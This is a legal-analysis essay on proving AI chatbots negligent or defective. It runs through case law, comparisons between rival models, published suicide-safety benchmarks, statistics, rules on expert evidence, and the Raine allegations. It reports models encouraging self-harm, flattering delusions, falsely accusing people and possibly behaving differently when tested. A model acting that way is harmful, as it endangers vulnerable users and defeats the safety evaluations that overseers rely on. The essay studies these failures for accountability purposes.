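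According to McGuireWoods, Zane Shamblin's parents point to guardrails used elsewhere. At trial, they would have to identify those guardrails and show that they would have worked in ChatGPT.

Even if Birch had a good safeguard, Alder did not necessarily have to copy it. In *Linegar v. Armour of America* (1990), a gunman killed a Missouri state trooper whose bullet-resistant vest did not cover his sides, although vests that wrapped all the way around were available. The Eighth Circuit overturned a verdict for the trooper's family because the open-sided vest was cooler and easier to move in, and anyone could see what it left exposed. The court held that a manufacturer does not have to sell only the safest version of its product. European law sets a similar limit by statute.

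Alder could argue that its model, like the vest, gives up some protection for other benefits, such as frank conversation with fewer interruptions, but users can't see from the chat window that the safeguards weaken after several hours. *Linegar* would be more useful to a provider that offered a strict and a permissive setting and explained the difference. Even then, it would be a weak defense against a claim by a third person hurt by a user who had chosen the permissive setting.

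### Comparing like with like

The front seats of the Volkswagen microbus were close to its nose, which left more room for passengers and cargo. Terri Lee Dreisonstok was sitting beside the driver when he took his eyes off the road to find the gearshift. The microbus hit a telephone pole, severely injuring her ankle and thigh bone. A trial judge found Volkswagen negligent because the passenger compartment could not withstand a head-on collision at 40 miles an hour.

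Judge Russell (1974), in *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk, A.G.*, reversed that decision for the Fourth Circuit. Dreisonstok's experts had measured the space in front of the passengers in the microbus and in a 1966 midsized Ford. The Ford had more, so they concluded that Dreisonstok would have escaped injury in it. They did not run crash tests or compare the microbus with other vans. Dreisonstok did not rebut Volkswagen's evidence that its van had at least as much crash space as similar vehicles.

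Russell held that a court must consider a vehicle's purpose and type. An earlier decision had required a convertible to be about as safe as other convertibles, because without a fixed roof it could not protect people in a rollover as well as a sedan could. Price also mattered because buyers can expect more protection from a Cadillac than from an economy car. If every vehicle had to match the standard American car, no manufacturer could introduce an unusual design.

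The ruling does not excuse every difference in safety between products. Russell accepted that a manufacturer must adopt a safer design if doing so would not substantially raise the price. The feature that made the microbus useful also made it dangerous, and anyone sitting in the front could see how short the nose was. Alder would have to explain what useful feature of its model makes it more likely to encourage self-harm.

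*Bittner v. American Honda* (1995) limits the comparisons a defendant can make. Honda defended its three-wheeled all-terrain vehicle with statistics on the risks of other products and activities. The Wisconsin Supreme Court distinguished similar vehicles, such as snowmobiles and minibikes, from unrelated activities, such as skydiving. The dangers of skydiving don't show whether Honda could reasonably have made its vehicle safer. For the same reason, Alder could not defend its model by showing that alcohol contributes to more suicides.

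### Which models are alike?

Alder cannot easily distinguish its model from Birch's, which has similar abilities and costs about the same. Other models will be harder to compare. Suppose a leading model earns its provider $20 per user each month, while a cheap one earns $1. The leading provider spends 50 cents per user each month on a second model that reads every reply. That is 2.5% of its revenue, but the same safeguard would take half of the cheap provider's revenue.

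Under *Dreisonstok*, a low-priced provider can seriously argue that it does not have to match a competitor's more expensive safeguard. The argument fails if a simpler filter would catch most of the dangerous replies for two cents. Unlike a safety feature in a car, a filter that costs millions to develop may cost very little to run for each additional user. A small company may also be able to buy one from a supplier.

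A companion app and a general assistant have different purposes, even when they run on the same model. The companion's provider could argue that users want warmth and long conversations, and that frequent warnings would spoil the product. This might justify a more affectionate tone than an assistant's, but it does not justify leaving out crisis detection, because a companion can be affectionate and still direct someone in danger to help. The companion's provider arguably has more reason than the assistant's to include crisis detection, since lonely people may spend hours a day with the app.

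Open and closed releases are also hard to compare. A provider that posts its weights cannot monitor conversations on other people's computers, so it would ask the court to compare its model only with other open ones. That comparison is fair if the complaint is about refusal training, which both kinds of release can include. But if the plaintiff argues that the provider should have kept the weights private, the comparison leaves out the decision the plaintiff is challenging.

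A general-purpose model therefore has no single set of comparable products. A coding assistant may be a fair comparison for a claim about insecure code but a poor one for Neil's claim. The most relevant products are similarly priced ones that people use for the activity that led to the injury. Even these comparisons are useful only if someone can measure the models' safety reliably.

### When nobody in the industry takes the precaution

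In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow off New Jersey. The tugs could have sheltered at the Delaware Breakwater, but the weather was fair when they passed it, and they had no radio sets that could have received the storm warnings in time. Judge Hand recounted in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932) that the trial judge found the tugs unseaworthy because they lacked such sets. The tugs' owner appealed.

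Hand upheld the decision. He accepted that an industry's usual practice is often a good guide to reasonable care, but said that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device and that courts have the final say on what care requires. He also found no settled practice to defer to, since some tugs had radios and others did not. He thought the owners who considered a radio necessary were right.

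Under *The T. J. Hooper*, a court could find Alder negligent even if no company ended dangerous conversations. Alder's defense would be weaker if nearly every other company ended them, because a jury could treat Alder's failure to do the same as evidence of carelessness. Alder could still explain why its situation was different.

The market for language models may often resemble the mixed practice Hand described, where some products have a safeguard that others lack. But one provider's choice does not prove that the others were careless. Birch may be too cautious, since a conversation cutoff can interrupt people who need to talk, whereas a radio was cheap and did not get in the crew's way. The jury would still have to weigh the benefits of Birch's safeguard against its drawbacks, as Hand did with the radio.

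### A provider that leads its industry

OpenAI cited its lead over other companies in its defense in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) recounts the facts. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a complaint that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT correctly summarized the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link instead, it said it could not access the internet. After he tried repeatedly, it produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from the foundation.

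The real complaint did not mention Walters. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, worked out within an hour and a half that the accusation was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI. The court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, but Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI on May 19, 2025.

Cason gave three reasons, each of which was enough to end the case:

- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the link, and OpenAI's terms warned of errors. He also knew from experience that it sometimes made things up.
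- **Fault.** Walters could not show that OpenAI was negligent. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it was probably spreading false information.
- **Damages.** Walters admitted that the output had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation for actual losses. He could not get punitive damages because, among other reasons, he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

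To prove negligence, Walters had to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), Cason found that he had "identified no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher" would have used. OpenAI's expert had testified that the company "leads the AI industry in attempting to reduce and avoid mistaken output", and Walters did not try to rebut that testimony.

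Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* quotes a passage from the order on why OpenAI had taken reasonable care. According to the passage, OpenAI had made an "industry-leading" effort to match ChatGPT's output to what users intended, which was meant to reduce hallucinations (false statements that models invent), and had repeatedly warned about them.

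Walters also made an argument that did not depend on comparing ChatGPT with other models. His lawyer told the court that a prudent person would not "unleash a system on the public" that makes up false statements about others, the ABA Journal reports. Cason replied, in passages quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog, that under that standard, a developer could not operate a language model, however careful it was, without being liable for every mistake, which would be strict liability.

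Her reply does not rule out the argument, drawn from *Lance v. Wyeth*, that releasing a particular model was careless because the danger was too great. But a plaintiff making it needs evidence of how serious the danger was and what could have reduced it. Walters had shown only that OpenAI knew its model would make mistakes.

Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented OpenAI, says the court found that OpenAI was not even negligent, because the company leads the industry in reducing hallucinations and works hard to warn users about them. This makes the ruling sound broader than it is. Cason had evidence from only one side, and it compared companies' efforts rather than their results. A company can try harder than its competitors and still have a higher rate of serious errors. It can also have the best record in an industry that is careless as a whole.

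The legal standard also favored OpenAI. Georgia defamation law measures a publisher's care against the skill and experience usual in its profession, so the industry's habits are part of the test. A court would judge Neil's negligence claim by the ordinary standard of reasonable care, and under *The T. J. Hooper* it could find a whole industry careless. If Alder proved that it led the industry, the jury could count that in its favor but would still have to consider the safeguard it left out.

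According to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*, a New York University law clinic urged the court not to give AI companies immunity and predicted that the court's analysis would help shape the law nationwide. The case's unusual facts make that less likely. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, finds the outcome hard to dispute because the only person who received the statement did not believe it. She expects the real test to come when people rely on false output or spread it widely.

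The order also came from a state trial judge, so it doesn't bind other courts. A better-prepared plaintiff could have called an expert to compare how often different models falsely accuse people of crimes, or to test Volokh's proposed automatic recheck of accusations.

### The provider's own earlier model

Comparing Alder's model with its predecessor avoids much of the argument about which products are alike, because the company, the customers and probably the price are the same. Alder would also have trouble calling a safeguard impractical if the company had used it a year earlier.

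Several plaintiffs have made this argument. Law360 reports allegations that providers had safer designs available and rolled some of them back for business reasons. In a complaint excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a woman alleges that a man used ChatGPT to write defamatory, clinical-style reports about her and sent them to her family and colleagues. She says OpenAI had removed safeguards from GPT-4o that required it to reject false premises and refuse harmful content. She also says she told OpenAI what the man was doing and that it did not intervene.

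A company can have a good reason to remove a safeguard. Alder may have dropped a rule because it kept cutting off bereaved users, or because it reduced the time people spent in the app. The first reason could support the new design in a risk-utility test, while the second would look bad to a jury. Alder's internal messages and test results would probably show which reason it had.

A plaintiff must also connect the safeguard's removal to the injury. Two generations of a model usually differ in their training data, size and instructions, so the older one may have been safer for some other reason. The best evidence would be a test of the new model with the old safeguard restored.

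Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits how Neil can use Alder's later improvements as evidence. A plaintiff cannot use a measure taken after the injury to prove negligence or a defect, because a company might otherwise put off repairs until the lawsuit was over. The plaintiff can still use the measure for other purposes, such as proving that it was feasible if the defendant disputes this. California's courts do not apply the state's version of the rule to strict liability claims, so Neil might be able to use a later fix there to prove a design defect.

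Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the injury, and this limit matters for a product that changes often. If Alder added a cutoff to a newer model in May but left Neil on the old one until he injured himself in June, the rule would not exclude evidence of the May improvement. Neil could ask why Alder had not given users of the old model the same protection.

### Which date counts when models change every month?

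In product cases, courts normally judge whether an alternative was practicable at the time of sale or distribution. Even in California, where jurors weigh the danger in hindsight, they consider whether a safer design was feasible when the defendant made the product. This is simple for a loader, which leaves the factory once, but harder for a closed release, where the provider can keep changing the model.

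Suppose Alder released its model in January, Birch introduced its cutoff in March, and Neil injured himself in June. If the relevant date is January, Neil must show that a cutoff was practicable two months before Birch offered one. The March launch is good evidence of this, because Birch must have spent some time building the cutoff. But Alder could reply that Birch relied on research published in February.

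Neil could argue that Alder distributes its model again with each update, or even with each reply, which would move the date to June. The June date suits a hosted service better than the January date, since Alder could have added a cutoff on any day in between. Courts have not settled this point. If they accept the argument, providers would have to keep up with safer technology for as long as they offer a model.

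The date matters less for negligence, because Alder's duty of care continued after the release. Jurors could ask when a careful company would have noticed Birch's cutoff, and how long it would have needed to test and install something similar. Three months might be enough to add a separate filter but not to retrain a model. If Alder had posted the model's weights in January, the later date would help Neil much less, because Alder could not change copies people had already downloaded.

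### When the average is good but one person is hurt

Alder might prefer to compare overall safety records. According to Ramakrishnan, most legal scholarship on AI liability concerns narrow systems, such as those that drive cars. That literature includes a detailed argument for judging a system by its record. In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Mark Geistfeld observes that cars with the same software drive the same way, so a whole fleet resembles one very experienced driver. He would judge the software largely by how safely the fleet performs in testing before sale, and would require manufacturers to warn buyers about the remaining risk of a crash.

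The approach has a clear advantage. A self-driving car may hit someone whom a human driver would have avoided and still prevent many other deaths. If courts looked only at that crash, they could discourage a car that makes the roads safer.

Safety comparisons are harder to make for chat models than for self-driving cars. A self-driving car's crashes per million miles can be compared with those of human drivers. Chat models have no similar record, and it is unclear what to compare them with, since a model may take the place of a doctor for one user, a search engine for another and no help at all for a third. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, points out that no system yet tracks the harms that AI causes, so the reported cases are only a minimum count.

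An average can also conceal a danger to a particular group. The following invented figures show harmful replies per million conversations with distressed users.

| Type of conversation | Alder's model | Birch's model |
|---|---|---|
| Short (90% of conversations) | 2 | 6 |
| Long (10% of conversations) | 22 | 6 |
| All conversations | 4 | 6 |

Alder's model has the better average but is much more dangerous in long conversations like Neil's. If a cutoff reduced its rate in long conversations to 6 without affecting short ones, its overall rate would fall from 4 to 2.4. The better average would then not excuse leaving out the cutoff, because Alder could have protected Neil while keeping its advantage in short conversations.

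The average would be a much better defense if the training that made Alder's model safer in short conversations also made it worse in long ones, and nobody knew how to separate the effects. A jury applying the risk-utility test could then accept the design, as it might accept a fuel tank that is safer in most crashes but more dangerous in a few. Neil could lose even though Birch's model would have been safer for him. But the average would not be a defense under the consumer-expectations test.

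Hilbert similarly argues that the law is concerned with absolute numbers, however small the percentage, and that "even a single case matters". OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that is 630,000 people. Although the estimate does not show that ChatGPT harmed any of them, it does show that a provider should expect many vulnerable users, so a safeguard that helps only a tiny fraction of them may still be worth its cost.

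### How comparisons affect what providers do

If courts treat the safest company in an industry as careful, that company has less reason to improve. Suppose it could prevent another $40 million of harm a year by spending $10 million. Under the Hand formula, it would be negligent not to. But if being the safest is a complete defense, it saves the $10 million by doing nothing.

Goldman argues that a company of OpenAI's size in effect sets the industry's standard, so it will probably always meet that standard, while smaller companies may lack the resources to do so. An article from AEI, a think tank, more optimistically suggests that *Walters* encourages all providers to make similar efforts against false output. Both could be right, because the ruling gives companies behind OpenAI a reason to catch up without giving OpenAI much reason to go further.

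Comparing models with their competitors can also keep safety standards low across the industry. Under *The T. J. Hooper*, common practice is not a complete defense. If it were, each provider could avoid liability for leaving out an expensive safeguard as long as the others left it out too, even without an agreement. But a plaintiff still has to prove what a more careful company would have done, which is difficult when no company has tried the safeguard.

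A provider may also worry that publishing details of a new safeguard will help people sue it, and this risk is greatest for its own products. If Alder announces a reliable crisis filter for its assistant, people harmed by its companion app will ask why the app did not have one. Rule 407 would exclude evidence of the filter only in suits by people injured before Alder introduced it, and only for some purposes. The announcement would also make it harder to defend removing the filter later.

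Once Birch has published a safeguard that works, its rival Alder can no longer easily claim that nothing could be done. Birch might welcome this, since it would force Alder to spend money that Birch has already spent. But Birch would also expect to be compared with a safer competitor one day, and might keep its methods secret for that reason.

Courts can reduce these problems by treating a rival's safeguard mainly as evidence that the safeguard is feasible, while still requiring proof that its benefits justify its costs. Providers would then not have to copy every precaution a competitor announces. But that proof is expensive. Goldman notes that evidence about industry standards already leads to costly disputes over what the industry is, what its standards are, and whether a defendant should have adopted a less common method that works better. OpenAI can afford such disputes more easily than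 a new company or an injured user.

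## Can the safety of two models be measured well enough for a court?

When Neil's lawyers entered his side of the conversation into Birch's model, it carried on in three of twenty runs, a failure rate of 15%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 36%. For Alder's model, the lawyers have only the one conversation that ended in an injury, so they have no failure rate to compare. To tell a jury that Birch's model is safer, they need an expert who has tested both models in the same way, and often enough to rule out luck. Several research groups published comparisons of this kind in 2026.

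### The same questions for five models

Cantor, Huang and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to models from five providers (*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, 2026). Clinicians had rated the risk of answering each question directly, from very low (national statistics) to very high (how to make an attempt succeed). In March 2026 the researchers asked each question 100 times in each provider's public app and 100 times through its application programming interface (API), which developers use to build their own services. A small language model sorted the 30,000 replies into direct and indirect answers, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 96% of a sample.

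The table gives the share of direct answers. The last three columns come from adding up the published results for individual questions.

| Model | All questions, app and API | Very high risk, API | Very high risk, app | User has suicidal thoughts and asks for advice, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.1% | 48.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.9% | 15.8% | 14.3% | 91% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 67.8% | 16.7% | 0.2% | 90% |
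| GPT-5.3 | 64.6% | 0.2% | 5.8% | 95% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 64.5% | 43.0% | 2.7% | 0% |

A lawyer could use these figures to argue either that Claude was safe or that it was unsafe. Claude gave the most direct answers overall and the most to very-high-risk questions through the API, but its app never answered a very-high-risk question directly. Grok's low overall figure may look cautious, but its app also never gave a direct answer to users who reported suicidal thoughts and asked for advice (last column), where a direct answer is the helpful response.

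*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Neil's situation by testing whole conversations. A language model played six people in a suicidal crisis, from teenagers to an elderly widow, and exchanged 20 turns with each public app. The researchers ran 960 conversations, 120 for each of eight set-ups. A second model counted instances of harmful behavior, such as glorifying suicide or discouraging human contact. The researchers classed five or more instances in a conversation as high-intensity harm.

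Claude Sonnet 5 reached that level in 10.0% of conversations, GPT-5.5 in 16.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 35.8% and Grok 4.3 in 82.5%. The companion app Replika reached it in 76.7%, and three Character.AI characters in 85.0% to 92.5%. Claude did best and Grok did worst among the general assistants, although in the first study Claude had given the most direct answers and Grok the fewest. The two groups tested different versions, which may explain part of the reversal. A single question also tests different safeguards from a long conversation like the one in which Neil was hurt.

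Both results also depend on what the researchers chose to count. Grok's replies matched the seriousness of the crisis in 85% of conversations, so it would have scored well on a test of whether models notice danger. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) reports a similar gap in 4,200 simulated conversations with six models. The models detected distress equally well whether or not the user was also delusional, but they differed in whether they acted on it.

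### A model can lead on one risk and trail on another

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests models on real conversations from 18 people who said chatbots had fed their delusions or otherwise harmed them. At each user message, the researchers gave the model up to 20 messages from the conversation and had it write the next reply. A small model from the Qwen family was sycophantic in 9.9% of its replies, the lowest rate of any model tested, against about 21% for GPT-5.4. But it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the replies scored for this, while GPT-5.4 did so in 63.2%. A plaintiff whose delusions a chatbot had flattered could therefore cite Qwen as the safer model, while Neil could cite GPT-5.4.

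There is a similar trade-off between refusing to answer and making false statements. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's models refused as many as 70% of the questions in its hallucination tests, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements. A person whom a model falsely accuses of a crime would prefer a model that refuses more often, but a person who needed the answer might prefer one that refuses less.

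OpenAI cautioned that it was not attempting exact, "apples-to-apples" comparisons. In one test, people had searched for prompts that defeated particular models, and OpenAI then tried those prompts on other models. This favors the other models, which may have different weaknesses. If Neil's expert finds prompts that defeat Alder's model and then tries them on Birch's, the comparison will have the same bias.

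An overall grade would not show such differences. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers twelve kinds of hazard and grades systems on a five-step scale from poor to excellent. Neil's jury would learn little from a good overall grade without the separate result for suicide and self-harm.

### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose an expert sends 1,000 dangerous prompts to each model and counts 12 failures by Alder's and 6 by Birch's. Alder's model seems to fail twice as often. If the failure rates are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> and each model gets *n* prompts, a 95% interval for the difference is roughly

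(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>) ± 1.96 × √[(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)) / *n*].

If the expert repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. The observed difference is 0.6 percentage points, and the interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.4. It includes zero, so the difference may be due to chance. With 120 and 60 failures in 10,000 prompts, the difference is still 0.6 points, but the interval narrows to between 0.3 and 0.9, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

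Sending the same prompts again is a poor substitute for writing new ones. Suppose the 10,000 replies come from 100 prompts, each sent 100 times. Replies to the same prompt tend to be alike. If their correlation is *ρ* and the expert sends each prompt *m* times, the variance of the result grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

Even a correlation of 0.1 gives a factor of 10.9, so the 10,000 replies provide about as much information as 917 independent ones. The interval widens to between −0.3 and 1.5 and includes zero again. The expert can recover some precision by comparing the two models prompt by prompt, but writing more prompts would help more.

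The study by Cantor and colleagues has 30,000 replies to only 30 questions, six of them in the very-high-risk group. Of the 86 direct answers the Gemini app gave in that group, 83 were to the same question. This is good evidence of how the app handled that question in March 2026, but much weaker evidence of how it handles dangerous questions in general.

The conversations that Liao and colleagues ran show beyond serious doubt that Grok and Claude differ in safety, but they do not show that Claude and GPT-5.5 do. High-intensity harm occurred in 12 of Claude's 120 conversations and 20 of GPT-5.5's. The interval for that difference runs from about −2 to 15 percentage points, even before accounting for the repeated use of the same six characters.

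Two models may differ in safety even when the interval for the difference includes zero. Neil has to show only that his claims are more likely true than not, and 12 failures by Alder's model against 6 by Birch's are still some evidence that Birch's is safer. But the data would not support an expert who told the jury that Alder's model was twice as dangerous.

### Long conversations and memory

Neil's model gave him a crisis line number several times before it encouraged him to harm himself. A test that used only single questions would probably have recorded only the good replies. Moore and colleagues measured the effect of conversation length by adding earlier messages from the same conversations. With 350 more messages, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

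An average over a conversation can hide the same problem. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 20-turn conversations. In the ChatGPT app, the two models referred users to outside help about equally often. But GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern is much safer for someone in Neil's position.

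Few tests cover what a service remembers from earlier days. Cantor's group suppressed memory features wherever it could, Kirgis's group used temporary chats, and Moore's group left memory systems out. This sensibly keeps one test from affecting the next, but it also leaves out any harm that built up over the three weeks Neil used the app. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift toward delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks.

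Simulated users can also behave unrealistically. In one conversation that Kirgis's group ran, the simulated user called a crisis line, rode in an ambulance and arrived at a hospital, apparently while still typing to ChatGPT. ChatGPT responded as if nothing were odd. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues asked clinicians to rate how realistic their simulated users were, and the ratings were mixed.

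Using Neil's real messages avoids that difficulty, but some of them answered things Alder's model had written and may make little sense after a different reply from Birch's. The lawyers could supply Alder's replies too and ask Birch's model only for the next one, as Moore's group did. This tests how Birch's model responds at the critical moment, but a conversation with that model might never have reached that point.

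Any model also tends to look safer in reruns than in the original transcript. In the conversations Moore's group selected, 86.2% of the original replies scored for delusional behavior showed it. GPT-4o had written most of those replies, but when the researchers reran it, the rate was 50.3%. They expected a drop because they had picked conversations that went badly, though missing system prompts and memory may also have contributed. If Neil's expert compares Alder's original transcript with new runs of Birch's model, Birch's will probably look safer even if the two models are identical, so the expert has to rerun both.

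### The app, the model and the version

A consumer app adds instructions, filters and other software to the underlying model. In Cantor's study, 24.8% of API replies to very-high-risk questions were direct, compared with 4.6% of app replies. Neil used Alder's app, so an API test could miss the safeguards that matter most to his case. The API result may be more relevant for someone hurt by a deployer's service, because the deployer may have added few safeguards.

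An expert can't assume that a model is safer in an app than through the API. Kirgis's group found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the app, but GPT-5 did slightly worse in the app. OpenAI had described the API versions as a way to test the models behind ChatGPT.

Results also go out of date quickly. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports that 12% of GPT-5's replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm were harmful, compared with 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. A jury's impression of OpenAI could therefore depend heavily on which version an expert tested. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, an earlier study by some of Cantor's group found Gemini the least direct of three chatbots in October 2024. By March 2026, Gemini's app gave more direct answers than any of the other four apps,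 though the earlier test used developer access and an older model.

Even the version name may not be enough to identify the model that was tested. Kirgis's group compared its October 2025 results for GPT-5 with another researcher's results from August, obtained through the same API under the same name. Harmful behavior had been about ten times as common as protective behavior in August, but protective behavior was far more common in October.

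A model may also behave differently if something in the prompt suggests that it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A language model could learn a similar pattern without anyone intending it. Moore's group worried that its privacy procedure had left signs of a test, because the procedure replaced real names with invented full names, some with professional titles, that looked out of place in casual chats. An expert can reduce this risk by using natural messages in the ordinary app and by checking whether small changes in wording alter the result.

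### Will the judge let the jury hear it?

In federal court, expert testimony comparing the safety of two models must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side calling the expert has to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. The rule has stated this burden expressly since December 2023, because some judges had been leaving doubts about reliability for the jury to resolve.

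The rule builds on *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The families of two children with serious birth defects blamed an anti-nausea drug that the mothers had taken. The lower courts excluded the families' experts because other scientists did not generally accept their methods. The US Supreme Court held that general acceptance was only one consideration. A judge can also ask whether the method can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong results, and whether standards control its use. The Court later extended this review to technical experts outside the sciences.

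The error rate will often be the hardest question for a test of language models, because another model usually grades the replies. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, Anthropic's models appeared to resist attempts to defeat their safeguards less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. When staff read the replies, they concluded that most of this gap came from errors by the grader, which tended to accept blunt refusals and mark down replies that redirected the user more subtly. An expert who reported only the automatic scores would have misled a jury about how much the models differed.

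Published studies vary a good deal in how well they establish that their automatic graders are accurate. Cantor's grader matched human reviewers 96% of the time on a simple question with two possible answers. Moore's judged subtler behavior and was right about 78% of the time. Six outside experts reviewed the definitions that Liao's group used, but this does not show that the grader applied them correctly. Bentley and colleagues checked their grader more directly, by comparing it with clinicians' ratings of 90 simulated conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, and the grader scored 0.81 with their consensus. A judge could reasonably accept a grader that agrees with clinicians about as well as they agree with each other.

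Test results must fit the dispute as well as being reliably graded. Even a sound study of single questions asked through an API is weak evidence of what Alder's app does after several hours. Courts also require experiments that recreate an accident to take place under conditions substantially similar to those of the accident. Neil's twenty runs would face a serious challenge on this ground, since nobody ran Alder's model for comparison and the test left out that model's side of the conversation.

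California's leading case, *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), also concerned a bad comparison. A small maker of dental implants said that the university had ruined its prospects by mishandling a clinical trial. Its expert estimated the lost profits at between $220 million and $1.2 billion by comparing the company with the industry's leaders, arguing that it was as innovative as they were. The trial judge excluded the estimate, and the California Supreme Court agreed, holding that judges must exclude opinions that are speculative, that rest on material an expert could not reasonably use, or that do not follow from that material.

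Under *Sargon*, an expert who compares Alder's model with Birch's must explain why the two are similar enough to compare, beyond both being "chatbots". California also requires general acceptance for some new scientific techniques, and Alder could argue that automatic grading is one of them. Having people grade the important replies would weaken that argument.

Under either rule, the judge decides whether the method is sound enough for the jury to consider, not which side's expert is right, so the test need not be perfect. If Neil's expert tests both apps with several hundred varied conversations, has clinicians check the grading and reports the uncertainty, Alder's criticisms of the details would probably be matters for cross-examination. An expert who took a ranking from a public leaderboard would have much more trouble getting it admitted.

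### Rerunning a retired model

Gringras points out that plaintiffs in these cases have unusually good evidence, because a transcript records every word and an expert can put the same question to the same model again. But the expert can repeat the question only while that model is available. In a closed release, nobody outside the company has a copy, and Alder may replace the version Neil used after only a few months. Neil's expert could test the current version, but Alder would answer that it is a different product, and its improvements may have removed the fault.

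To replay Neil's conversation with and without a proposed safeguard, the expert needs the old version, and more than its weights. Neil's lawyers should ask Alder to preserve:

- **the exact version** that served Neil on each day, since a provider may give different users different versions;
- **the system prompt, temperature and routing software**, because an app may pass sensitive conversations to another model, as Kirgis's group says ChatGPT does;
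- **the filters and monitoring tools**, with the settings that decided when they intervened;
- **Neil's account data**, including whatever the service had stored about him from earlier conversations;
- **the complete logs**, with times, hidden instructions and any safety alerts.

Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to keep relevant evidence. If it fails to do so and electronic evidence is lost, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a federal judge order measures to make up for the loss. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can tell jurors to presume that the evidence was unfavorable to the company, or even decide the case against it. But if Alder retired the model on schedule before it had any reason to expect a claim, Neil may have no remedy, so his lawyers should write to the company about his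 claim as early as they can.

Alder will not want to hand over its weights, which may be its most valuable trade secret. Federal discovery rules allow a party to test electronic material, so the judge could let Neil's expert run the old version on Alder's computers under a confidentiality order. The expert would need to confirm that Alder had restored the right version with the right settings, for example by replaying ordinary conversations from the old logs and checking whether the replies are similar to the original ones.

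If no working copy survives, the expert could use Alder's logs of how the old version answered other users in distress. These conversations are real and include the effects of memory and the app's own software. They are also extremely private, so a court would probably limit the sample and require Alder to remove names. A published study of the same version might also help if its authors recorded the date and kept the replies.

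Birch's model also changes, so if the lawyers ran their twenty tests in December, they may have measured safeguards that Birch did not have in June, when Neil was injured. The lawyers would need to learn which version Birch offered in June and whether the company still has it. Birch is not a party to the case, but the court can order it by subpoena to produce evidence, although Birch will have its own secrets to protect.

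## What evidence would show how carefully a model was tested before release?

An expert who reruns Alder's old model can show how often it encourages people to harm themselves. Neil's negligence claim also depends on what Alder knew before the release and what it did about it, and most of that evidence is in Alder's own files. The suits against OpenAI are the best guide so far to what plaintiffs hope to find in such files, although nearly everything in those suits is still an allegation.

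### What the Raines allege about GPT-4o

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their account of the model's release is in the *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers at Edelson PC filed later that year.

The Raines allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch to May 13 when he learned that Google would present its new Gemini model on May 14. They say this cut months of planned safety testing to one week, a figure their lawyers attribute to unnamed "reports". They also allege that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

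OpenAI also changed its instructions on self-harm. Its July 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. Five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced them with a document called the Model Spec. Under the new document, the model should let distressed users feel heard, point them to help and "not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

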